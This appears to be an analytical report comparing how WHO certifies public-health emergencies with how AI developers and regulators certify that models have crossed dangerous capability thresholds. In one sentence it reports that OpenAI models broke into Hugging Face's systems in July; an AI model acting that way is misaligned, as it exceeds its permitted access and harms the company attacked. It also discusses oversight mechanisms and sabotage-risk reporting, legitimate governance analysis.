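A WHO review committee's report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), rejected both charges. The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO or tried to, and concluded that WHO had delayed phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions. It also insisted that critics should judge WHO by what it could have known at the time.

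Early evidence had been alarming. A study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico found that 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. In August an American presidential advisory council described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate. But the deaths were unusually concentrated among younger people. Working-age adults were 12 times as likely to die as in a typical flu season.

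The review was not entirely independent. WHO's Director-General had proposed it, and one of the original reviewers, John Mackenzie, had chaired the Emergency Committee. He resigned from the review partway through and appeared before it as a witness. But the review committee took testimony in public, had free access to WHO's internal documents and criticised WHO on several points. WHO had kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until August 2010, although five of them and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. It had consulted only some of the members before moving from phase 4 to phase 5. It had also altered an online description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" without explaining why, leading people to suspect that it had quietly changed the definition.

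In April 2009 a new virus was crossing borders and nobody knew how deadly it was. That met the condition for declaring an emergency, so the declaration was not strictly a false alarm. But the forecast of the pandemic's severity was wrong, and WHO had no consistent way of telling the public that a pandemic can be both real and fairly mild.

### Ebola in 2014 and 2019: twice late

The West African Ebola epidemic became public in Guinea in March 2014. WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared a public health emergency of international concern on 8 August, after almost 1,000 deaths, according to DW's *WHO needs reform over Ebola crisis* (2015). The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts set up at the request of WHO's governing board, called the delays in declaring the emergency "significant and unjustifiable".

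What WHO knew at the time counts against it in the Ebola case. Experienced staff at headquarters and in the African regional office had sent warnings, some after working in the affected countries. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel could not tell whether senior leaders never received these messages or failed to see their importance. CTV News reported that internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO resisted declaring an emergency for months after staff had considered it. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, had also raised the alarm.

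Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and local teams had contained them, so it was reasonable for WHO to think in March that this one would probably be small too. By July the disease had reached cities in three countries, and the earlier outbreaks were no longer a good guide.

In the eastern DRC outbreak that failed to trigger the World Bank's bonds, the government notified WHO on 1 August 2018, and WHO declared an emergency 350 days later, on 17 July 2019. *When does a major outbreak become a Public Health Emergency* (Durrheim, Gostin and Moodley, 2020) lists what the Emergency Committee knew at its meetings. In October 2018 there were 216 confirmed cases and 139 deaths. By June 2019 there were also four confirmed cases in Uganda, which the committee described as "not unexpected". When the committee advised a declaration, there were 2,501 cases and 1,668 deaths, about three quarters of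 all deaths in the outbreak.

Durrheim and his co-authors argue that the outbreak met the criteria well before the declaration, since the regulations require only a risk of international spread. The wording of the regulations strongly supports this argument. They also note that the declaration coincided with more money and attention, and that cases then fell sharply, but this is weaker evidence because vaccination and contact tracing had also had a year to take effect.

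The committee's members were late by the wording of the definition, but anyone who doubted that the disease would spread widely abroad was largely right.

### Covid-19 in January 2020: a divided committee

China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan to WHO on 31 December 2019. The Emergency Committee met on 22 January and could not agree, so Tedros asked it to meet again the next day. By then China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, the virus was passing from person to person, and infected travellers had reached several other countries. WHO (2020) reported that several members still thought it too early to declare a PHEIC, "given its restrictive and binary nature".

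A week later the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared a PHEIC on 30 January. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) reports that by that date there had been 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths in China, and 83 cases in 18 other countries.

Youngmee Jee, a South Korean virologist and one of the committee's 15 members, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that there was no declaration at first because a PHEIC "requires a consensus of committee members". The regulations contain no such requirement, and Tedros could have declared a PHEIC on 23 January. The custom of seeking consensus, which even a committee member took for a rule, seems to have delayed the declaration by a week.

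The effect of that week is less clear. Many governments did little in the month after the declaration and might have done no more with an extra week. But the outbreak arguably met the definition on 23 January, since it had already reached other countries and the committee agreed that the situation was urgent. WHO was probably a week late, a much smaller failure than either of its delays over Ebola.

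### How hindsight distorts the verdict

All four verdicts come from people who already knew the outcome. The alarm over H1N1 looked hysterical because the virus turned out milder than expected, and the silence over Ebola looked negligent because thousands died. But a certifier who estimates a 10 per cent chance of disaster and declares an emergency has not made a mistake if the disaster doesn't happen.

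Correct decisions not to declare an emergency also attract little attention. When Middle East respiratory syndrome spread in South Korea in 2015, WHO sent a joint mission but did not declare an emergency. Few people now discuss that decision, because the outbreak ended. Studying only controversial cases will therefore make certifiers seem wrong nearly every time.

A successful emergency declaration can prevent the events that would have shown it was needed. If it brings in enough doctors and money to stop an outbreak at 50 cases, critics can point to the low count and question whether the declaration was justified. Nobody can observe the epidemic that would otherwise have followed.

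Asking what the certifier knew at the time removes only some of these distortions. An organisation's leaders can know less than they should because they did not ask, or because middle managers did not pass on warnings, as may have happened at WHO in 2014. A fair review has to cover what the staff knew as well as what the leaders were told.

Certifiers could make later reviews easier by recording a probability whenever they consider an event. If they gave each of 50 events a 20 per cent chance of being an emergency, about ten should turn out to be emergencies. With 12 events in 19 years, WHO would need decades to test its judgement this way. But even from a single recorded figure, reviewers could tell whether a committee had not declared an emergency because it thought the danger unlikely or because it thought a declaration would do harm.

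### Why certifiers get it wrong

Poor evidence leads to honest errors. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel blames part of the delay in 2014 on unreliable reports, families who hid sick relatives, and agencies that defined cases differently or would not share their data. The panel also describes pressures that would have distorted the decision even with perfect data. WHO was reluctant to challenge governments, worried about the affected countries' economies, and had been criticised for declaring an emergency over H1N1.

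In effect, a certifier sets the cut-off for declaring an emergency by weighing the harm each kind of error would do to itself, rather than to society. Suppose a missed emergency does the world nine times as much harm as a false alarm, but the responsible official expects equal blame for either. A declaration is then best for the world once the probability of an emergency passes 10 per cent, but the official waits until it passes 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, the official stays silent even though everyone else would be better off with a declaration.

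Jansen (2021), in *Administrative Law Rules and Principles in Decisionmaking of the World Health Organization*, notes that critics found WHO too slow and deferential over Ebola, while its approach to swine flu led to "worldwide overreaction". With the same evidence, a lower threshold for declaring an emergency gives fewer misses but more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse, so WHO can reduce both only with better evidence.

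Trade losses are another reason to stay silent. Katz reports that in 2009 some countries stopped importing American pork, although cooked pork does not transmit the virus, and others quarantined North American travellers who might never have been near an infected person. During the Ebola epidemic more than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO had advised. Such losses follow a declaration whether or not the emergency is real, so they make a false alarm more harmful and a correct alarm less useful. If F is 1 and M is 9, a loss of 1 on every declaration raises F to 2, lowers M to 8 and doubles the cut-off from 10 to 20 per cent.

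National officials feel these pressures before WHO hears of an outbreak. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed the government offices that report to WHO, and 133 replied. Of these, 28 per cent worried that contacting WHO early would attract needless media attention, 25 per cent that it would alarm their own government, and 18 per cent that it would lead to travel or trade restrictions. Another 42 per cent had none of the listed worries, though officials may have understated their fears because WHO had commissioned the survey. About 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO.

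Fear of losing credibility is harder to assess. There is good reason to think that criticism over H1N1 made WHO more cautious in 2014, but this does not show that governments ignored WHO's later alarms because of H1N1.

WHO could relieve the pressure by adding an early warning that frightens fewer trading partners. Such a warning would have a smaller F, so WHO could issue it at a lower probability. The panel on Ebola and the Covid-19 committee both asked for an intermediate level. Durrheim and colleagues propose three levels: a dangerous outbreak in one country, limited spread in several, and large clusters in several. The DRC outbreak would probably have reached their lowest level in October 2018. However, a committee under pressure might settle for a lower level when it should choose a higher one.

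### The price of delay

A certifier that does not declare an emergency today can usually declare one next week, so most decisions are between declaring now and waiting. The harm from waiting depends on how fast the emergency grows. Something that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. If cases double every week, a four-week delay multiplies them by 16.

The DRC outbreak grew from 216 to 2,501 cases in the 273 days between October 2018 and the declaration, doubling about every 11 weeks. At that rate, a week's delay adds only about 6 per cent to the case count. A committee that considers each postponement separately can therefore easily overlook that cases multiplied almost twelvefold over the whole delay.

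China's confirmed Covid-19 cases multiplied by nearly 14 in the week between the committee's two January meetings, a doubling time of less than two days. Infections were almost certainly growing more slowly, because some of the rise in confirmed cases came from laboratories catching up on people who were already ill. If infections were doubling every four days, they multiplied by about 3.4 that week.

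If the certifier will know for sure in a week, M in the cut-off rule becomes the extra harm done by acting a week later, rather than the harm done by never declaring. Suppose that an outbreak would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm if the response began today, and that the harm grows in proportion to the number of cases. If cases double every 11 weeks, waiting a week does about 0.6 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the certifier should declare now only if the probability of an emergency is above 63 per cent. If cases double every four days, waiting a week does about 21 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the cut-off falls to 4.5 per cent.

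So the same committee can be right to wait for better data on one outbreak and wrong to wait on another, even when the evidence is equally good. These figures depend on the answer arriving in a week and on a declaration speeding up the response. Waiting is less useful if the first assumption is false, and does less harm if the second is.

### Combining certifiers

Adding a second certifier changes the rates of both missed emergencies and false alarms. Suppose each certifier declares an emergency in 90 per cent of real emergencies and 20 per cent of other cases, and that they judge independently. If both must agree, they catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of real emergencies and raise a false alarm in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of other cases. If either can declare alone, they miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of real emergencies but raise a false alarm in 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent of other cases.

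The last column of the table shows the weighted total of errors per 100 events, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 9. It assumes that ten of the events are real emergencies.

| Rule | Real emergencies declared | Non-emergencies declared | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 90% | 20% | 27 |
| Two, both must agree | 81% | 4% | 20.7 |
| Two, either is enough | 99% | 36% | 33.3 |
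| Three, any two must agree | 97.2% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

Requiring two out of three certifiers to agree produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than relying on a single certifier. Neither of the two-certifier rules reduces both. The ranking of the other three rules depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, letting either of two certifiers declare an emergency is much better than requiring both to agree, although two out of three is still the best of the four rules.

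A requirement for unanimity becomes harder to meet as a group grows. If fifteen members judged independently and each recognised 90 per cent of real emergencies, all fifteen would recognise a given emergency only about 21 per cent of the time. A real committee does better because its members hear the same briefing and can persuade one another. Even so, a custom of waiting for consensus, like the one Jee describes, biases a committee against declaring an emergency.

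These figures are correct only if certifiers make mistakes independently, which bodies that share data, like WHO and Africa CDC, seldom do. Suppose a health ministry hides 5 per cent of real emergencies from both bodies, and each body misses 10 per cent in total, including the hidden ones. If either can declare alone, they catch 94.7 per cent of emergencies between them, instead of the 99 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent, so they miss about five times as many. If two of three such certifiers must agree, they catch 94.2 per cent instead of 97.2 per cent. Adding more certifiers cannot raise the share above 95 per cent.

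Shared errors also weaken the protection against false alarms. A false positive from one laboratory, like the Kinshasa result in May 2026, can mislead two committees as easily as one. If two certifiers made exactly the same mistakes, requiring both to agree would leave the false-alarm rate at 20 per cent. Certifiers with separate data may still share the same worries about trade or blame. If one announces its finding first, the other's agreement is weaker evidence, as it was when WHO's committee endorsed the Ebola declaration of May 2026.

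## Who certifies that an AI threshold has been crossed today?

OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each decide whether their own models have crossed a capability threshold, the point at which a dangerous ability triggers extra safeguards or a halt. Companies that build the most advanced models usually test them for such abilities, which include breaking into well-defended computer systems and helping someone make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in the published policies of nine developers, including these three.

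### How three companies decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each describe how test results lead to a decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses** | Staff, in a Capabilities Report | Staff experts, in a Risk Report | Staff, using early-warning tests |
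| **Who advises** | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | The staff who draft a response plan |
| **Who decides** | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |
| **Who hears about it** | A board committee, and the public at major releases | The board, a separate trust, staff and the public | Governments, in serious cases |

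OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and has committed to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

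The process starts with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would suggest a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, then reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study. The scores do not bind the group, because the framework calls for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. If the group finds the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

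The Safety Advisory Group is the closest thing OpenAI has to a certifier. It also approves the accounts of possible harm that the thresholds are based on, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI decides when a model needs outside testing.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely practice follows the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews the report on every covered model. The new wording may only be loose drafting, but it is also consistent with a weaker rule.

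A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. It covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under both, OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

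Anthropic makes its findings in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. The board and the Trust need to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

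Anthropic has more detailed rules than OpenAI on outside review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. They see a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot overturn the decision. A review is compulsory if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review, even if Anthropic has not reached that conclusion.

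In the 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs tests designed to give a warning before a model reaches one. Internal councils review the company's response, and a model that has reached a level can go on general release only after an internal body accepts the written case that it is safe. If the company concludes that a model poses an unaddressed, material risk to public safety, it aims to inform the authorities.

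### What follows from a finding, and who can change the test

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. The company still promises to delay in some cases, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

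This change gives a company less reason to overlook a crossing, because the company expects that acknowledging one will only require it to write another report. The new policy may therefore make companies more honest in their findings while reducing the effect those findings have.

The companies also write the definitions they apply. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise have been but other factors slow it enough that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The explanation is reasonable and the company published it, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach.

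Only governments, not WHO's Director-General, can amend the definition of an international health emergency. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the findings and also propose changes to the policy that sets the test. Those changes require approval from the board, which consults the Trust first.

Companies have a good case for changing their thresholds, since nobody in 2023 could have known exactly which abilities would matter. A fixed definition can fail as badly as the formula in the pandemic bonds did. But outsiders can more easily trust a revision made well before the company has a model near the threshold.

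### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether an unreleased model, later named GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

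On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. On 18 August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

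On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

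Even with this evidence, someone had to judge whether successes against the systems tested showed an ability to attack "many" critical systems. OpenAI based its conclusion on the tests as a whole, as its framework allows. A stricter reader might have asked for a longer list of systems, and a more cautious one might have declared the threshold crossed on 7 August.

According to its governance framework, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This works like the intermediate alarm that WHO's advisers have wanted, since it starts some protective measures while testing continues.

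OpenAI publicly reported that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it held back parts of the model's development and release. This is evidence against the prediction that self-certifying companies will always miss crossings that cost them money. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to the threshold, however, because OpenAI also paused some training because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, in July.

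The Critical finding also disrupted OpenAI's work less than one might expect. In the same post, OpenAI announced that its safeguards were good enough for release, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the launch to 3 September, two days later. The company had restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before the finding. Its framework calls for a halt when a model is Critical and the necessary safeguards have not been specified. By the time OpenAI formally called Astra Critical, it believed it had those safeguards, so it never had to apply that rule in full.

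The published account contains no evidence that OpenAI timed the finding for this purpose, and testing continued throughout August. But a company that decides when to make a finding can finish its safeguards first. An outside certifier with the same evidence might have made the finding earlier, when it would have stopped more work.

A high rating can also help to sell a product. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers with a Critical cybersecurity rating, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that its predecessor had been rated only High. The higher rating makes the model more attractive to customers who want to find flaws in software, whereas a finding that a chatbot can help people make nerve gas would not help to sell it.

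OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was in the middle of a rewrite. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the same two conditions as in 2025, which at least avoided changing the definition while the model was under review.

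### Opus 5.5: over one line but not the next

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In September 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist when working on new weapons whose effects could be as bad as those of Covid-19 or worse. There are perhaps only hundreds of such specialists.

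The CB-1 finding required little change, because Anthropic's policy for models at that level is to maintain or improve the protections it already has, including automated filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic did not make the CB-2 finding, which would have created new work. It would have had to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and send policymakers recommendations.

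The finding may still be correct. It is much harder to determine whether a model can replace a rare specialist than whether it can help a novice, and a test score cannot show this directly. Anthropic had also revised the CB-2 definition in May, four months earlier, to match the threat it was worried about more closely. The policy explains the revision in a single line, so readers have to compare the two versions to see whether the threshold became easier or harder to meet.

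Anthropic has admitted that such judgements are getting harder. In February 2026 it concluded that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its stronger models. When OpenAI has the same kind of doubt, it treats the threshold as crossed. Anthropic kept its negative finding but did something similar to what a positive finding would have required. Both approaches make the outcome depend less on one uncertain judgement.

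### The AGI clause: when the developer gains from a finding

Most capability thresholds impose duties on a developer, but a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, promised OpenAI a benefit. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording from 2019 to 2026.

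In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and it later explained that its own board would determine when it had attained AGI. This was self-certification, as in the Weimar constitution, and it gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI too early. Even unused, the power to declare AGI gave OpenAI leverage, because Microsoft could not be sure how long its rights would last. Microsoft therefore had a reason to develop its own models and to argue that any particular system fell short of AGI.

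OpenAI also had good reasons to be careful. It depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and a doubtful declaration would probably have ended in court. The definition would have been hard for a judge to apply, because people can disagree about which work is economically valuable and what it means to outperform humans at most of it.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems were capable of generating the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

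This is a strange definition of intelligence, since a very popular but limited product might meet it, while a system that surpassed every scientist would fail if it could not earn enough. It made more sense as a way of protecting Microsoft. OpenAI could no longer escape the licence by pointing to an impressive model unless that model was also capable of earning what the investors were due.

The test still required judgement, because deciding whether a system has the "ability" to generate profits means forecasting them. OpenAI had a reason to make an optimistic forecast, which Microsoft had a reason to dispute, since it would lose its rights just as the technology became most valuable. A test based on recorded profits would have been easier to check but would have been met later.

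Under new terms announced in October 2025, an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This reduced the temptation to make a false declaration, because OpenAI would have to persuade people outside the company. The announcement did not say who would choose or pay the panel, or what evidence it could demand, so outsiders could not assess its independence.

The terms also reduced what either company could gain or lose from a declaration, so both had less reason to fight over the panel's finding. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. A declaration could therefore shorten Microsoft's access to them by at most about five years, though it would also end Microsoft's position as the exclusive seller of some OpenAI services.

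Under the announced procedure, the panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI declared it. If OpenAI had reached AGI but not declared it, perhaps to avoid regulators' attention, the panel would have had nothing to examine.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that their definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later they announced terms that seem to have made both irrelevant. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read this as the end of the AGI clause.

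Fixed dates remove the need for a certifier and leave neither company with a financial reason under these terms to claim or deny that AGI has arrived. This was a sensible solution to a commercial dispute, because AGI had mainly determined how long each side would be paid. Fixed dates would not work for a safety threshold, where protection has to start when the danger does. No panel ever ruled on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so the clause provides no example of how outside experts would handle the question.

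### What can outside bodies do?

The European Union has gone furthest in moving certification away from the companies. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject that argument.

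The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level. The panel must give reasons, but its alert is only advice, and the Commission decides whether to certify. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

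The designation is an outside finding, made by a body that does not profit from the model, but it is broad. Leading models have exceeded 10²⁵ operations since about 2023, so the designation does not distinguish an ordinary new model from one that can break into hardened systems. The developer makes that distinction. OpenAI, for example, assigns a model to a risk tier based on its own assessment, according to its governance framework, which is the public summary of its safety rules under the EU's code of practice. The Commission can investigate further, test a model itself and call on a developer, under threat of fines, to restrict or withdraw it. These powers could let the Commission challenge a company's finding, but they do not require it to make its own finding for every model.

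California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. No state official decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties in court. A judge could therefore have to consider whether a company had reasonable grounds for its finding about a threshold, much as the Canadian courts considered whether the cabinet had reasonable grounds.

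Illinois and California have also turned to outside audits. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can usefully report that staff skipped a test or another required step, but a company can follow every step and still misjudge the model. Unless the law lets the auditor substitute its own conclusion, the developer still certifies whether a threshold has been crossed.

Technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute test models, often before release. The institute can advise ministers and developers and publish its findings. It isn't a regulator, it needs companies' agreement to access unreleased models, and from the start it has declined to certify any system as safe. Its influence therefore comes from the quality of its tests and the embarrassment a developer would suffer for ignoring them.

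In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could see test results as they arrived and notice if a finding was taking suspiciously long to emerge. They could advise the company, but the terms of their access would determine whether they could also warn the public or a government. Neither promise gave them the power to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

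In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors can report on the controls but have no legal authority to certify that a model is too dangerous to release.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the least involved with individual models. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to summarise the scientific evidence once a year without prescribing policy. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and it can only report. An annual summary might help governments agree on what a dangerous ability is, but a yearly cycle is slow compared with a model release. OpenAI took 25 days to move from doubt to a finding on Astra and released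 the model two days later.

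## What evidence would an outside certifier of AI triggers need?

Suppose a law imposed new duties on developers once "AI has doubled the pace of AI research, and the effect is sustained". Such a trigger would reflect the worry that AI systems could help build successors with dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. An outside certifier would have to answer four questions, and the developers hold most of the evidence.

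| Question | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| How fast were AI systems improving before? | Older models' scores on a fixed set of tests | Partly public |
| How fast are they improving now? | The newest models' scores on the same tests, including unreleased models | The developer |
| How much of the change is due to AI? | Computing power used, staff numbers, work records, interviews | The developer |
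| Does the change last? | The same measurements, repeated over an agreed period | The developer |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public test results cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that showing this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the existing evidence insufficient and notes that it depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

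The certifier would also need a baseline for measuring any speed-up. Suppose AI systems used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale, but would now improve by only 5 without AI tools because the easy ideas have run out. If AI tools keep the pace at 10, they have doubled it, but anyone comparing this year with last year will see no change. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, as reworded in July 2026, does not count that case. Comparing one year with another is easier to check because nobody has to estimate how research would have gone without AI, but the certifier still has to rule out other causes of a speed-up, such as a bigger budget for computers.

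### Leading a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains its scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

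Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. An outside certifier would want to re-rate a sample by hand, since a model might systematically overrate or underrate AI's contribution.

In the same month, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model.

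Both findings can be true, because the index measures a share of the work and the trigger is about speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the whole job would take 74 per cent of the old time, a speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. If AI instead halved the time needed for 90 per cent of the work and made no difference to the rest, the speed-up would be 1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 1.8, still short of double. AI may also take on jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, which raises its share of the work without speeding up the next model's arrival.

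According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Even if they were right, by the same arithmetic, a twelvefold gain on 52 per cent of the work and no gain on the rest would make the work as a whole only 1.9 times as fast.

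The figure may well be wrong, because it comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, and judged that a staff survey in it provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A certifier can use such surveys to decide where to look, but should not base a finding on them.

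### What METR found inside Anthropic

The nearest thing to an outside test of this trigger is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing researchers and studying internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models.

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

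Anthropic had trained three models that it had not released, the last of them in September and October, and these affected the answer. thezvi points out that the estimate was about 1.7 without the most recent internal models, and that someone who saw only public releases could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A certifier without access to unreleased models might therefore have found no sustained change.

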